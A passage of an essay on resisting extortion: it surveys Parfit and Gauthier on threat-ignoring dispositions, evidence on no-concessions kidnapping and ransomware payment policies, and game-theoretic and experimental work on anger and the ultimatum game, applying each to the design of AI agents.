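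However, Gauthier thought it could be rational to carry out a threat at a loss as part of a policy. A firm that always retaliates against price cuts may lose money on one act of retaliation and still be better off than it would have been without the policy. In such cases, his test compares the loss from the act with everything the policy has gained or can be expected to gain. It rules out what he called apocalyptic threats, where the loss would exceed those gains. He suggested that the rational answer to someone considering a threat may be "a policy of threat resistance", but did not work out what such a policy would be.

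By his test, an agent should refuse threats only up to a limit. Suppose that refusing saves it from 20 threats, at 10 each. It should then refuse a stray threat of 30, which still leaves it 170 ahead, but give in to one of 300, because refusing would leave it 100 behind. A threatener who can work out the limit will threaten something above it.

### What the designer chooses

A designer chooses an agent's disposition rather than its individual acts. Parfit and Gauthier would both install a disposition to refuse if they expected it to do better than the alternatives. Whether the final refusal is rational doesn't affect the expected total, which already includes 30 for each stray threat. The designer of the threat-ignorer would have to estimate how often the man with the bomb is likely to lapse and make a threat anyway.

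The dispute still matters if the agent can reason about its own disposition. If a threat arrives despite the agent's disposition to refuse, an agent that agrees with Parfit will conclude that paying is better. If it can act on that conclusion, its disposition was never fixed, and a threatener who foresees this can extort it. An agent that agrees with the early Gauthier will still refuse and won't consider this a mistake.

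Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Gauthier discusses, shows how hard it can be for a reasoning agent to bind itself. A wealthy scholar will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, he believes that you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning that would make you ill for a day. You need not drink it, since the money will already be in your account by then. But if you know that you will have no reason to drink it in the morning, you can hardly intend to at midnight. Gauthier's answer is that the rational person drinks. Parfit thought that people could acquire dispositions they believed irrational to act on, though they might need drugs or hypnosis.

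A developer can shape an agent's dispositions from outside, so the agent does not have to persuade itself to adopt them. One way of doing this resembles a proposal by MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*. He notes that Gauthier's later theory has an odd result. People who most want to avoid a harm cannot deter it by threatening to retaliate, because their aversion to harm makes retaliation irrational. He proposes that they first change their aims so that they want what the commitment requires. Many philosophers would call this bad faith in a person, but a developer who gives an agent a strong preference for refusing extortion is only setting its initial aims. The agent will then refuse without any conflict, but its owner still loses the 30.

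One safeguard is to let the agent give in when refusing would be disastrous. Parfit grants Gauthier's point that any such exception might make the disposition less valuable. An exception for disasters gives a threatener a reason to threaten disasters. Letting the owner switch off the refusal has a similar drawback, because the threatener can take the demand to the owner. An agent with neither safeguard will one day let everything be destroyed rather than give up a coconut, if it meets enough stray threats. The designer has to decide which of these risks is smaller. Another possibility is for the agent to refuse only some of the time, which is discussed later with policy reasoning.

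In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell retells Parfit's story with Tom, who wears a bomb and makes Joe shine his shoes until Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore threats. A commenter objected that Joe only needs to be believed irrational, and that this requires actual irrationality only because Tom can read his mind. When threateners can't see a real agent's disposition, convincingly pretending to ignore threats deters just as many of them as actually ignoring them, and lets the agent give in when a threat comes anyway. But the agent has to give in secretly, or later threateners will know that it can be extorted.

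### Governments that refuse kidnappers

Some governments have tried something close to fixed refusal with kidnappers. The United States traces its no-concessions policy to 1973, when the terrorist group Black September took hostages in Khartoum and murdered the American ambassador and his deputy. When kidnappers make threats despite such a policy, the hostage suffers, usually without having had any part in choosing it.

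Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) make the best statistical case for deterrence in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They divided countries into three groups by how often kidnappers obtained concessions for their citizens, and fitted a model in which the rate of kidnapping can shift at particular dates. In 2001–2013, terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. In 1978–2013, the figure was 26% to 57%.

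Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, lists how often kidnappers obtained concessions in these data:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union except British | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries reputed to make concessions | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The gap between countries thought to refuse and countries thought to pay is surprisingly small. In the later period, about one in ten American cases ended in a known concession, compared with about one in four for countries with a reputation for paying. Secret payments probably explain part of the small gap, since governments that pay usually deny it. Some of the American cases may also involve concessions by other governments.

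Other studies found no sign that refusing to pay ransoms deters kidnapping. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) used public sources to compile a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. The hostages included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British, and the number from each country had no clear link to its ransom policy. Jenkins reports a similar finding by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, who studied kidnappings by jihadist groups for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center in 2015. They found no discernible increase in kidnappings of French citizens, although the media often criticised France for paying.

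These counts are weak evidence against deterrence because they don't account for how many people of each nationality were within a kidnapper's reach. If twice as many Americans as Italians worked in Iraq, we would expect twice as many American hostages even if each person faced the same risk. Brandt and colleagues avoid part of this problem by following changes over time, but their result has another explanation too. A group that controls lawless territory may find it easier both to win concessions and to kidnap again, even if the concessions don't cause the later kidnappings. The numbers are also small. Jenkins counts 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, or about eight a year. A political scientist's overview at Good Authority notes the same split in the research, with several think-tank reports finding no deterrence and a limited academic literature finding that concessions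 encourage hostage-taking.

The studies agree much more about what happens to the hostages. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. In Syria, Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held, but all four of its American hostages died. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups executed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages.

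These figures are enough for a rough version of the stray-threat calculation. If policy explained the whole difference in outcomes, refusing would raise the share of hostages not freed from 19% to 75%. Refusal would then leave fewer people unfreed only if it cut kidnappings to below about a quarter of what they would otherwise be. The execution rates give almost the same threshold, since 12 is about a quarter of 47. Brandt and colleagues estimate that concessions lead to 64–87% more kidnappings, so refusing would cut the number only to 53–61% of what it would be with concessions. On that basis, refusal would leave more hostages unfreed and more executed.

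Policy probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Jenkins points out that jihadists were intensely hostile to the United States and wanted revenge, and that the British were fighting them too. With the same estimate of deterrence, refusal would break even if it raised the share not freed from 19% to somewhere between 31% and 36%. The calculation also leaves out what kidnappers do with the money. France offers a partial check because it became tougher after 2010, which allows a comparison within one nationality. Twelve of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's data came after that change. But at least five of the twelve followed rescue attempts or threats of them, and France kept paying some ransoms, so this isn't a clean test of refusal either.

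Jenkins explains the weak evidence of deterrence by suggesting that kidnappers may not know about the policy, believe it, or care. Remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally impaired, carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings, and he thinks it unlikely that they understood American policy. Others had reason to doubt it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon, and Lebanese groups released some captives while taking more. The United States also exchanges prisoners in wartime and lets families and companies pay ransoms. These distinctions make sense to American officials but may seem inconsistent to a kidnapper. According to Good Authority's *4 takeaways about the end of the Gaza hostage crisis*, most hostages anywhere go free in exchange for concessions. In the Gaza war, Israel released more than 3,200 Palestinian prisoners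 and detainees for 155 hostages.

Kidnappers who don't care whether their demands are met are harder to deter, because refusal doesn't take away what they want. They may want publicity or a shield against bombing, or they may make a demand they know the government will reject so that they can blame it for the killing. In the running example, if the threatener gains more than 6 from carrying out the threat, that gain exceeds what it loses by making the threat and carrying it out, so even a target that is certain to refuse is worth threatening.

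Refusal can also move threats to somebody else. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, urban guerrillas turned to corporate executives, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Italy and Colombia banned ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect, and Jenkins warns that a ban may drive negotiations underground. Payments are hard to trace even without a ban. Legalbrief's *Sahel kidnappings for ransom experiences major shift* gives an estimate that European countries paid al-Qaeda and its affiliates in the region 125 million dollars between 2008 and 2014, and reports that the United Arab Emirates allegedly paid 50 million in October 2025.

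Jenkins thinks that catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. This fits the model: if the risk of punishment raises the cost of making a threat from 1 to more than 10, the threatener loses even against a target that always pays, so deterrence doesn't require anyone to sacrifice a hostage by refusing to pay.

### Banning ransomware payments

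Ransomware gangs, which encrypt files and sell the key, lose almost nothing by withholding it, so the refusal threshold in the running example is close to 0.9. Victims have often refused at far lower rates. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) cites a survey in which almost half of the business representatives said ransomware had hit their organisations, and 70% of those said the organisation had paid.

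Britain plans to raise the refusal rate by law. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) announced on 3 December that the government would ban schools, councils and hospitals from paying ransoms. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that the ban will also cover operators of critical infrastructure and that the government will include it in the forthcoming National Security Bill. Because the ban is not yet law, it is too early to know whether it works.

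The expectation that a payment ban will work rests mainly on the incentive argument. The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) reports that 72% of consultation respondents supported a ban for the public sector and critical infrastructure, and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered. The 233 survey responses came from people and organisations who chose to take part, and the Home Office warns that they don't represent the general population. The survey recorded what respondents expected and didn't compare attacks before and after a ban.

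The ban's effect depends on when attackers find out whom they have hit. A gang that picks its victims by name can leave hospitals alone and attack private firms, so the ban protects hospitals by shifting attacks to others. Respondents to the consultation worried about this kind of displacement wherever rules covered only part of the economy. A gang that breaks into any vulnerable computer and looks up the owner afterwards responds to the average refusal rate. If a fifth of its victims always refuse because of the ban and the rest refuse 30% of the time, the average is 44%, well below the 90% threshold. The attacks therefore continue, and the hospitals can't pay to end them.

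Hidden payments would weaken the ban further, and some respondents feared that organisations would pay through entities outside the UK. For victims not covered by the ban, the government had considered requiring a licence before payment. Under the December plan, Martin reports, medium and large organisations must report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days, but they disclose a payment only after making it, too late for officials to stop it.

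North Carolina and Florida already ban public bodies from paying ransoms. The Record's *An inside look into states efforts to ban govt ransomware payments* quotes a North Carolina official as saying that the law takes the decision about paying "off the table", much as a time lock does for a bank clerk. North Carolina's ban includes schools, while Florida's leaves out educational institutions, StateScoop reports. The White House-backed Ransomware Task Force wanted to discourage payments as far as possible but could not agree on prohibiting them.

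The argument over schools and hospitals is about who loses when an attack comes anyway. TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* cites the attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, in which a delayed result contributed to a patient's death. The case shows how large $h$ can be, although it doesn't show that paying would have saved the patient. The Home Office has acknowledged that its proposals could fall hardest on small businesses that can't afford specialist insurance or help with recovery. Guy Segal of Sygnia, which negotiates with ransomware gangs, called never paying "a privilege that governments can afford". Sygnia's negotiators also expected some attackers to respond to a ban with more aggressive or personal threats, and noted that it would not affect attackers with geopolitical motives.

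Several respondents to the British consultation asked for exemptions where the consequences would be severe, as in schools and hospitals. An exemption would help the victims of stray attacks, but it has the same flaw as letting an AI agent give in when the threatened harm is disastrous. A gang that knew the rule would try to cause damage severe enough to qualify.

Backups avoid some of this trade-off by reducing the harm. If a victim can restore its files for 8, it will refuse a demand for 10 even without a ban or fixed disposition, and a stray attack costs it 8 instead of 30. *On the Economics of Ransomware* uses a game-theoretic model to show numerically that coordinated investment in backups can deter attacks. Backups do not help against a gang that has copied the files and threatens to publish them.

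## Anger as a commitment to refuse

An angry person who refuses a demand may know exactly what she will lose. She refuses because, at that moment, she would rather hurt the other party than avoid the loss. Parfit's threat-ignorer needed a disposition that overrode her interests, whereas anger changes what a person wants when the demand arrives.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out this idea in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank developed it in a book a year later. In Collins's (2012) summary, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, a calm victim of cheating often lets it go because she would lose more by punishing the cheat than she would recover. An angry victim punishes him anyway, so people who know her temper are less likely to cheat her. Frank also explained why evolution might have produced anger rather than plain foresight. People give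 much more weight to immediate losses than to later benefits, so the future value of a tough reputation may not be enough to make them fight, whereas anger makes fighting attractive straight away.

### How much anger is needed

Suppose that refusing gives the target a satisfaction worth $a$. Against a committed threatener, refusing is then worth $a - h$ to the target and giving in is worth $-d$, so it refuses when

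$$a > h - d = 30 - 10 = 20$$

The satisfaction doesn't reduce the damage. If the target is an AI agent, its owner still loses the 30 and gets none of the satisfaction.

A fixed amount of anger makes the target refuse when the threatened harm is small, but not when it is large. With $a$ at 25, the target refuses when the harm is 30 but gives in once it exceeds 35. A threatener who knows this can threaten 36, and in this model there is no extra penalty for making the larger threat. To prevent this, anger would have to grow with the harm. If $a$ is a fixed fraction of $h$, the target refuses at a harm of 30 only if that fraction exceeds 2/3, and at a harm of 300 only if it exceeds 29/30. Anger that strong is practically the same as fixed refusal. Weaker anger has the same flaw as an exception for disasters, because a threatener can still get its way by threatening a large enough harm.

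### Anger depends on what the target expected

Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games*, give a more exact account of where $a$ comes from. They assume that people become angry when they are frustrated. Frustration, $F$, is the gap between what a person expected to get and the best she can still get. An angry person then maximises

$$\text{own payoff} - \theta \times F \times \text{other party's payoff}$$

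where $\theta$ measures how prone she is to anger. The more frustrated she is, the more she will pay to make the other party worse off.

In the running example, a target that didn't foresee the threat expected to lose nothing. Once threatened, it must lose at least 10, so $F$ is 10. Refusing turns the threatener's gain of 9 into a loss of 6, a difference of 15. The target's satisfaction from refusing is therefore $\theta \times 10 \times 15 = 150\theta$, and it refuses if $\theta$ is above about 0.13.

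The size of the threatened harm does not affect the target's satisfaction from refusing, because the target can still avoid the harm by paying. If the harm is 300, the target refuses only if $\theta$ is above 1.93, more than fourteen times the threshold for a harm of 30. A larger demand does make the target angrier. With $\theta$ at 0.2, the target refuses a demand of 10 backed by a harm of 30. It gives in to a demand of 8, because its satisfaction from refusing is 20.8 and it loses 22 more by refusing than by paying. The threatener can therefore demand 8 and still make a net gain of 7, so the target's anger limits how much it can be made to pay but doesn't stop the extortion.

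Anger also depends on the target not expecting extortion. Battigalli and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Ann can offer Bob an even split of 2 each or a greedy split of 3 for her and 1 for him. Bob can reject the greedy offer, which leaves both with nothing. If he expects the even split, a greedy offer frustrates him, and he rejects it if $\theta$ is at least one third. Ann foresees this and offers the even split. If he expects the greedy offer, it doesn't frustrate him, and he accepts it however hot-tempered he is. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning neither player has a reason to change course given what the other does.

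Extortion has the same two equilibria. If the target expects to be left in peace, a threat would make it angry enough to refuse, so nobody threatens it. If it expects to pay, a threat doesn't make it angry enough to refuse, so it pays. For example, victims who have paid a gang protection money every month for ten years are unlikely to get angry enough to stop. An AI agent whose anger depended on its expectations would also stop refusing after enough successful extortion, unless its builder kept those expectations from changing.

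In a third equilibrium, the threatener makes threats only some of the time and the target refuses with probability 0.6, the refusal threshold. In this equilibrium, more irritable targets face more threats. The threatener makes a threat about 15% of the time when $\theta$ is 0.2 and about 39% of the time when $\theta$ is 1. A very irritable target has to expect threats fairly often, because otherwise each one would anger it enough to make it refuse every time.

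Even so, Battigalli and colleagues prove that anger never leaves the second player worse off in two-player games of this kind, as long as the first player knows how prone to anger the second one is. The proof assumes equilibrium play, so it doesn't cover cases where a threatener misjudges the target or makes a threat by mistake. The result can also fail with two second players, since one's anger may push the first player into a choice that hurts the other.

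In another version of the model, people get angry only about harm they think somebody intended. If Bob is sure that Ann meant to offer an even split, he treats a greedy offer as a slip and accepts it. Such a person would hand over the coconut after a momentary lapse. But Bob's anger no longer guarantees an even split, because Ann can expect him to excuse a greedy offer.

### Showing a temper in time

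Anger deters a threatener only if extortion attempts reliably trigger it and the threatener can foresee this. But anger can easily start for the wrong reason. In another example from Battigalli and colleagues, a handyman hits his own thumb with a hammer and takes it out on his apprentice. An agent with a similar temper might reject a fair trade because something unrelated had just gone wrong.

Frank responded to the problem of visibility by arguing that emotions are hard to fake, so other people can rely on them. Collins doubts this, because emotions seem easy to fake and many psychopaths appear trustworthy. Frank himself expected honest people and cheats to coexist. Cheats would do well if everyone were honest, because nobody would bother to check. If almost everyone cheated, the few honest people would gain by seeking each other out. Someone making a threat should therefore expect some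 displays of anger to be bluffs.

Lawrence Ian Reed, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker tested whether an angry face makes a threat more believable. According to PsyPost's *Angry faces back up verbal threats making them seem more credible*, 870 people took part online. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes the design. Each participant proposed how to divide a dollar with another player, who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Before making the offer, the participant saw a written demand and a short video of the other player's face. When the demand was for 70%, participants offered more on average if the face was angry than if it was neutral. The expression made no difference when the demand was for 50%, because that demand was believable anyway.

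The other player was in fact an actress trained to look angry. The experiment shows that people respond to an angry face and that someone with a prepared message and no real grievance can produce a convincing one. An AI agent can produce angry words or an angry face very easily, so a threatener has even less reason to treat them as evidence of what the agent will do.

The video also arrived before the offer, whereas people usually show anger after somebody has provoked them. That is too late to stop a threatener that has already committed itself. Deterring such a threatener takes an existing reputation for losing one's temper.

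### Whether anger survives when nobody can see it

In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari studied whether evolution would remove a tendency to reject profitable deals, using a method now known as the indirect evolutionary approach. In this approach, people act on their preferences, including any taste for punishment, but their material gains and losses determine which preferences spread. A preference that sometimes makes people act against their material interests can still survive if others see it and treat them better because of it.

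In the running example, anger spreads if threateners recognise an angry target in advance, and leave it alone, more than two thirds of the time. The same bound applies to fixed refusal.

Now suppose that threateners can't tell angry targets from calm ones. While fewer than 60% of targets are angry, threateners gain by threatening everyone. Angry targets lose 30 each time and calm ones lose 10, so anger dies out. If more than 60% are angry, deliberate threats stop, but calm targets are protected too and lose less to each stray threat. The angry share slowly falls below 60%, and then the threats return. Developers who copied whichever AI agents had lost least would select against anger in the same way.

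Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved more general results in 2007 for people who meet at random and play a symmetric game. When players can see each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give them more on average. When they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, so nobody could gain materially by changing only their own behaviour.

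These results apply to extortion only by analogy, because threateners and targets have different roles. They also don't entirely rule out hidden anger. Even in material terms, it is a Nash equilibrium for the threatener to make no threats and the target to refuse any that come, because if no threats come, the target never suffers the consequences of refusing. Hidden anger hurts the target materially only when stray threats occur.

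### Does the theory make sense?

Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as strategic signals*, argue that Frank's theory shares a flaw with Gauthier's account of promises. On their reading, both theories let a player choose an option that is worse for her whatever anyone else does, such as cooperating in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. They agree with the game theorist Ken Binmore that no consistent mathematics can describe such a choice. In game theory, a payoff should include everything the player cares about. If anger makes a target prefer refusal, −30 is the wrong payoff for refusing, and the table describes the wrong game. If −30 is right, the target doesn't prefer refusal, so it won't refuse.

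The best reply is to use separate numbers for what a player loses materially and for what it wants, as Battigalli and colleagues and the evolutionary models do. An angry target is then an ordinary maximiser whose preferences differ from its material interests, and the mathematics is consistent. This reply seems to me sufficient for the anger model, though it requires giving up the idea that an agent can adopt such preferences just because they would be useful. They have to come from evolution, upbringing or a developer.

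Ross and Dumouchel also defend part of Frank's theory. They treat emotions as public signals, with meanings fixed by culture, that help people settle which game they are playing. On this view, emotions can act as commitments in assurance games, where each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to, but not in prisoner's dilemmas. Although extortion isn't an assurance game, it too has more than one equilibrium, so a display of anger could help settle whether both sides expect refusal or payment. This account suits AI agents better than Frank's because it doesn't require any inner feeling.

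### Experiments on announcing a costly refusal

In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) tested the frustration theory with 294 participants at Virginia Tech. In each of 20 rounds, with changing partners, the first player could share 20 dollars or grab most of it. In one version, sharing gave the first player 7 dollars and the second 13, while grabbing gave them 17 and 3. After a grab, the second player could accept the split or punish by leaving both with nothing. In half the sessions, the second player could send a message first.

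The second player is in the position of an extortion target, because punishing means refusing at a cost to hurt the other side. About 54% of the messages announced that the sender would punish a grab. In the shorter of the two games, these announcements had the following results:

| | Message announced punishment | Other message |
|---|---|---|
| First player shared | 65.8% | 46.4% |
| Second player punished after a grab | 43.1% | 17.6% |

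People who announced punishment faced fewer grabs, but they were more than twice as likely to throw away their remaining money when one came. Even so, they usually didn't punish first players who ignored the announcement. Part of the difference in punishment may come from who made the announcements, since people who said they were willing to punish unfair offers made more of them.

The experimenters decided which sessions allowed messages, so comparing sessions with and without them avoids that problem. Across both games, first players shared 58% of the time when messages were possible and 41% when they were not. Messages therefore reduced grabbing, but second players punished about 30% of grabs in both cases.

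There is some evidence that anger was involved. Second players who expected the first player to share were more likely to punish a grab, as the theory predicts. On a scale from 0 to 10, second players rated their anger at a grab in the shorter game at 4.6 on average, and those who rated it above 5 punished more often. They gave these ratings at the end of the experiment, so some may have been explaining their earlier choices.

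In the shorter game without messages, second players punished 65% of grabs when punishing cost them 1 dollar, but only 8% when it cost 5. At 5 dollars, punishing took 15 from the first player. In the running example, refusing leaves the target 20 worse off and the threatener 15 worse off. If those units are dollars, the target needs a $\theta$ four times as high as a second player needed to punish at a cost of 5. Few people punished even at that price, although first players rarely shared in that version, so many second players may have expected a grab and felt little frustration. These results make it doubtful that ordinary human anger would be enough to resist serious extortion.

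Other experiments give mixed evidence. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Promises and Punishment*, found that people were more likely to punish a partner who had broken a promise, which fits the idea that raised expectations lead to anger. But Ellingsen and Johannesson, in *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, found that promises were more credible than threats among people who could invest in a joint project and then lose out to their partner. The result for threats doesn't settle much, because only five people had to decide whether to carry out their threat and only one did, as Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2019) note in *Threats*.

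Anger also protects a target only if the target can deprive the extorter of something. Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen, in *Hold-Up*, found that the prospect of revenge protects an investor only if the investor controls the proceeds. Similarly, a target's anger matters less to a data thief who can sell the files to someone else for almost as much as the ransom.

### Fear and provocation

A threat can frighten its target as well as anger it, and fear makes people comply. Reed and DeScioli describe fear as a mechanism that weighs danger against the benefit of ignoring it. A lizard, for example, flees when the risk from an approaching predator outweighs the benefit of staying. If fear adds a cost $f$ to refusing, the target refuses only when $a - f$ exceeds 20. In the frustration model, anger doesn't grow with the threatened harm, but fear presumably does. An AI agent that copied human reactions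 faithfully would therefore be most likely to give in to the largest threats. A developer could leave out the fear, but the agent would no longer react as an angry person does.

A known temper also gives other people a way to control the agent. Battigalli and colleagues describe an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Alex Imas in which one player could anger an opponent before a contest by making him stay behind to do boring tasks. Angry opponents did better in a contest of strength but worse in one that required clear thinking. In *Anger and Strategic Behavior*, Proto and Castagnetti report a similar drawback in a preregistered experiment. They angered some participants before a game in which players do well by working out how others will reason, and the angry participants chose numbers further from the equilibrium.

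Someone who wants to harm a target can exploit its temper more directly. A competitor could pose as the ransomware gang holding the target's files and send an insulting demand, so that the target breaks off talks with the gang and loses the files.

### Anger on both sides

Anger can also make threateners more credible. An uncommitted threatener would otherwise back down, but it will carry out the threat if a refusal makes it angry enough to value revenge at more than 5. The target needs a satisfaction of more than 20 to refuse, so in this example anger helps the threatener more easily than the target.

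Research on international crises provides some evidence that anger helps people who make threats. *Anger Expressions and Coercive Credibility in International Crises* (Yoon, 2025) combined a dataset of leaders' statements with an experiment and found that threats were more credible when the leader expressed anger. Threats without anger had little credibility and could backfire.

If both sides can become angry, one side's temper also changes what the other side learns from an attack. Suppose that members of two groups meet repeatedly, that either group may be hostile or friendly, and that a friendly gesture is sometimes mistaken for aggression. After an apparent attack, a friendly group may retaliate because it now thinks the other group is hostile, or because it is angry. If the other group is known for its temper, an attack is weaker evidence of hostility, since a friendly group might also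 have attacked out of anger. The first group is then less likely to retaliate.

But in a model of this kind, a friendly group doesn't gain by becoming more prone to anger. It retaliates more often and faces more aggression in total, even though the other side has become more forgiving. It would do better if others merely believed it was more prone to anger.

Whether the conflict can end depends on what sets off the anger. If people get angry only when aggression is worse than they expected, a long conflict stops making them angry, and someone eventually tries a friendly gesture. If every apparent attack makes them angry and both groups are prone enough to anger, the fighting never stops once it starts. Two AI agents with a fixed angry response to every hostile message could get into such a conflict if one of them misread a single message.

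## What rejected offers in the ultimatum game show

The share-or-grab games that Dufwenberg and colleagues used to study anger are simplified versions of the ultimatum game, the standard laboratory test of whether people will give up money to refuse an offer. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split, and if the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, because the alternative is nothing. A proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount the rules allow. This is the same backward induction that leads a calculating target to pay a committed threatener.

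People rarely play this way. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment in 1982, using sums of 4 or 10 German marks. Falk gives the main results in the lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*. The average offer was 37% of the sum, and 7 of the 21 proposers offered half. When the participants played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

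Later experiments gave similar results. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Average offers in single groups ranged from 26% among 21 people in Peru to 51% among 11 in Japan.

Most rejected offers are low. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) reports that about half of responders reject offers below 30% of the total. *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis, finds that most responders reject once offers fall to 20% or less. There are large exceptions in both directions. *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a CORE Econ textbook unit, reports that almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%. *Fairness Without Punishment* (Henrich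 and Henrich) found that most people in two Fijian villages would accept an offer of zero.

*The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) pooled data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly with changing partners, and found that experienced responders rejected low offers more often and high offers less often. If people rejected offers because they didn't understand the game, or didn't grasp that they would never meet the proposer again, they should reject less as they gain experience. Responders were also less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one had been larger. That is roughly what the frustration theory of anger predicts, since a generous offer raises expectations for the next one.

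### Whether a readiness to reject pays

High offers don't prove that proposers fear rejection, because they might simply want to be fair. The dictator game separates the two motives. It has the same sum and the same two players, but the second player has to take whatever the first one gives. *Social preferences across different populations* compares 96 results from ultimatum games with 144 from dictator games:

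| Average offer | Ultimatum game | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 41.5% | 25.3% |
| Estimate for the most developed country | 38.3% | 20.6% |
| Estimate for the least developed country | 42.5% | 36.5% |

So the power to reject raises offers by about 16 percentage points on average. In the least developed countries the estimated gap is only 6 points, which is not statistically significant. Proposers there seem to offer almost as much when responders can't reject. The Fijian villages are a more extreme case, since proposers don't risk rejection from responders who would accept zero.

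Rejections also cost responders money, but a rough calculation suggests that larger offers still leave them better off than recipients in dictator games. Responders in the studies that Oosterbeek and colleagues combined rejected 16% of offers. If those offers were as large as the rest, responders would have taken home about 34% of the sum. Rejected offers are usually smaller than average, so the true figure is probably higher. Recipients in dictator games get about 28%, according to a meta-analysis by Christoph Engel cited in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023).

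The fear of rejection is also well founded. Suppose that half of responders reject an offer of 29 out of 100, and almost all accept 50. A proposer who offers 29 keeps 71 half the time, or about 36 on average. One who offers 50 keeps about 50. Even a proposer who cares only about money should offer something close to half. (Responders don't have to reject every low offer to achieve this, which is the idea behind refusing at random as a policy.)

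However, responders share this protection as a group. The players are usually anonymous, so a proposer has to respond to how people behave on average. A responder who privately intends to accept anything gets the same high offers as everyone else and never loses money by rejecting one. The same problem arose for hidden anger in the evolutionary argument.

Responders who can talk to the proposer do somewhat better. Dufwenberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Rachel Croson and others in which responders who threatened to reject low offers received higher ones. These responders were also more likely to reject the low offers they did get. In another experiment, by Frederick Rankin, responders could make a nonbinding request for a particular amount. Proposers offered more when responders asked for more, but responders who could make requests also rejected more often. Both results resemble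 those for announced punishment in the share-or-grab games.

### A model of reputation

Nowak and colleagues asked what would happen if proposers could learn how a particular responder had behaved before. In their model, a player's strategy consists of the share $p$ they offer when proposing and the smallest share $q$ they accept when responding. Players are equally likely to be in either role, and higher-earning strategies spread through imitation or inheritance.

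They started with a simple version that has only a high and a low offer. Say these are 40% and 10%. Three kinds of player matter:

- Greedy players offer 10% and accept anything.
- Soft players offer 40% and accept anything.
- Firm players offer 40% and reject 10%.

Without information about the past, greedy players win in the end. As long as everyone around them offers 40%, soft and firm players earn the same because nobody tests whether they would accept less, so their relative numbers drift at random. Once there are enough soft players, greedy players can exploit them and take over.

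A little information changes this. Suppose that players who normally offer 40% sometimes find out that a responder accepts low offers, and that they then offer less, so that their average offer to such people falls by $a$. Soft players now earn less than firm ones and lose ground to them. In a population of greedy and firm players, the greedy ones take over only if their initial share is above

$$1 - h + a$$

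where $h$ is the high offer. With $h$ at 0.4 and $a$ at 0.1, that is 70%. Since firm players win from most starting points, random changes in the population favour them in the long run.

Nowak and colleagues then simulated the full game with 100 players, who each played about 50 rounds in each role per generation. A fraction $w$ of the population learned of each accepted offer. Proposers offered the smaller of their usual share and the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted, and occasionally tried a little less. When $w$ was zero, offers and demands both ended up close to zero. As $w$ rose, they moved towards half.

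The even split comes partly from Nowak and colleagues' assumption that no player demands more as a responder than it would keep for itself as a proposer. Without that limit, responders would end up with almost everything if proposers knew exactly what each responder would accept. A visible readiness to refuse can therefore let an agent impose a bad deal on others as well as protect itself from one.

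The model supports the earlier conclusion about visibility, and in it proposers need only a small chance of learning about past concessions. But building a reputation costs little in this model, because a player who rejects a 10% offer gives up only a tenth of one sum and has many more rounds in which to benefit. By contrast, each refusal of a committed threat in the running example loses 30.

### Anger or lack of thought

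A responder could reject a low offer out of anger, too little thought, or a considered view that low offers deserve refusal. These would be very different things to build into an AI agent. Researchers have tried to tell these causes apart by scanning responders' brains, making them wait, removing the other reasons to reject, and giving them something else to think about.

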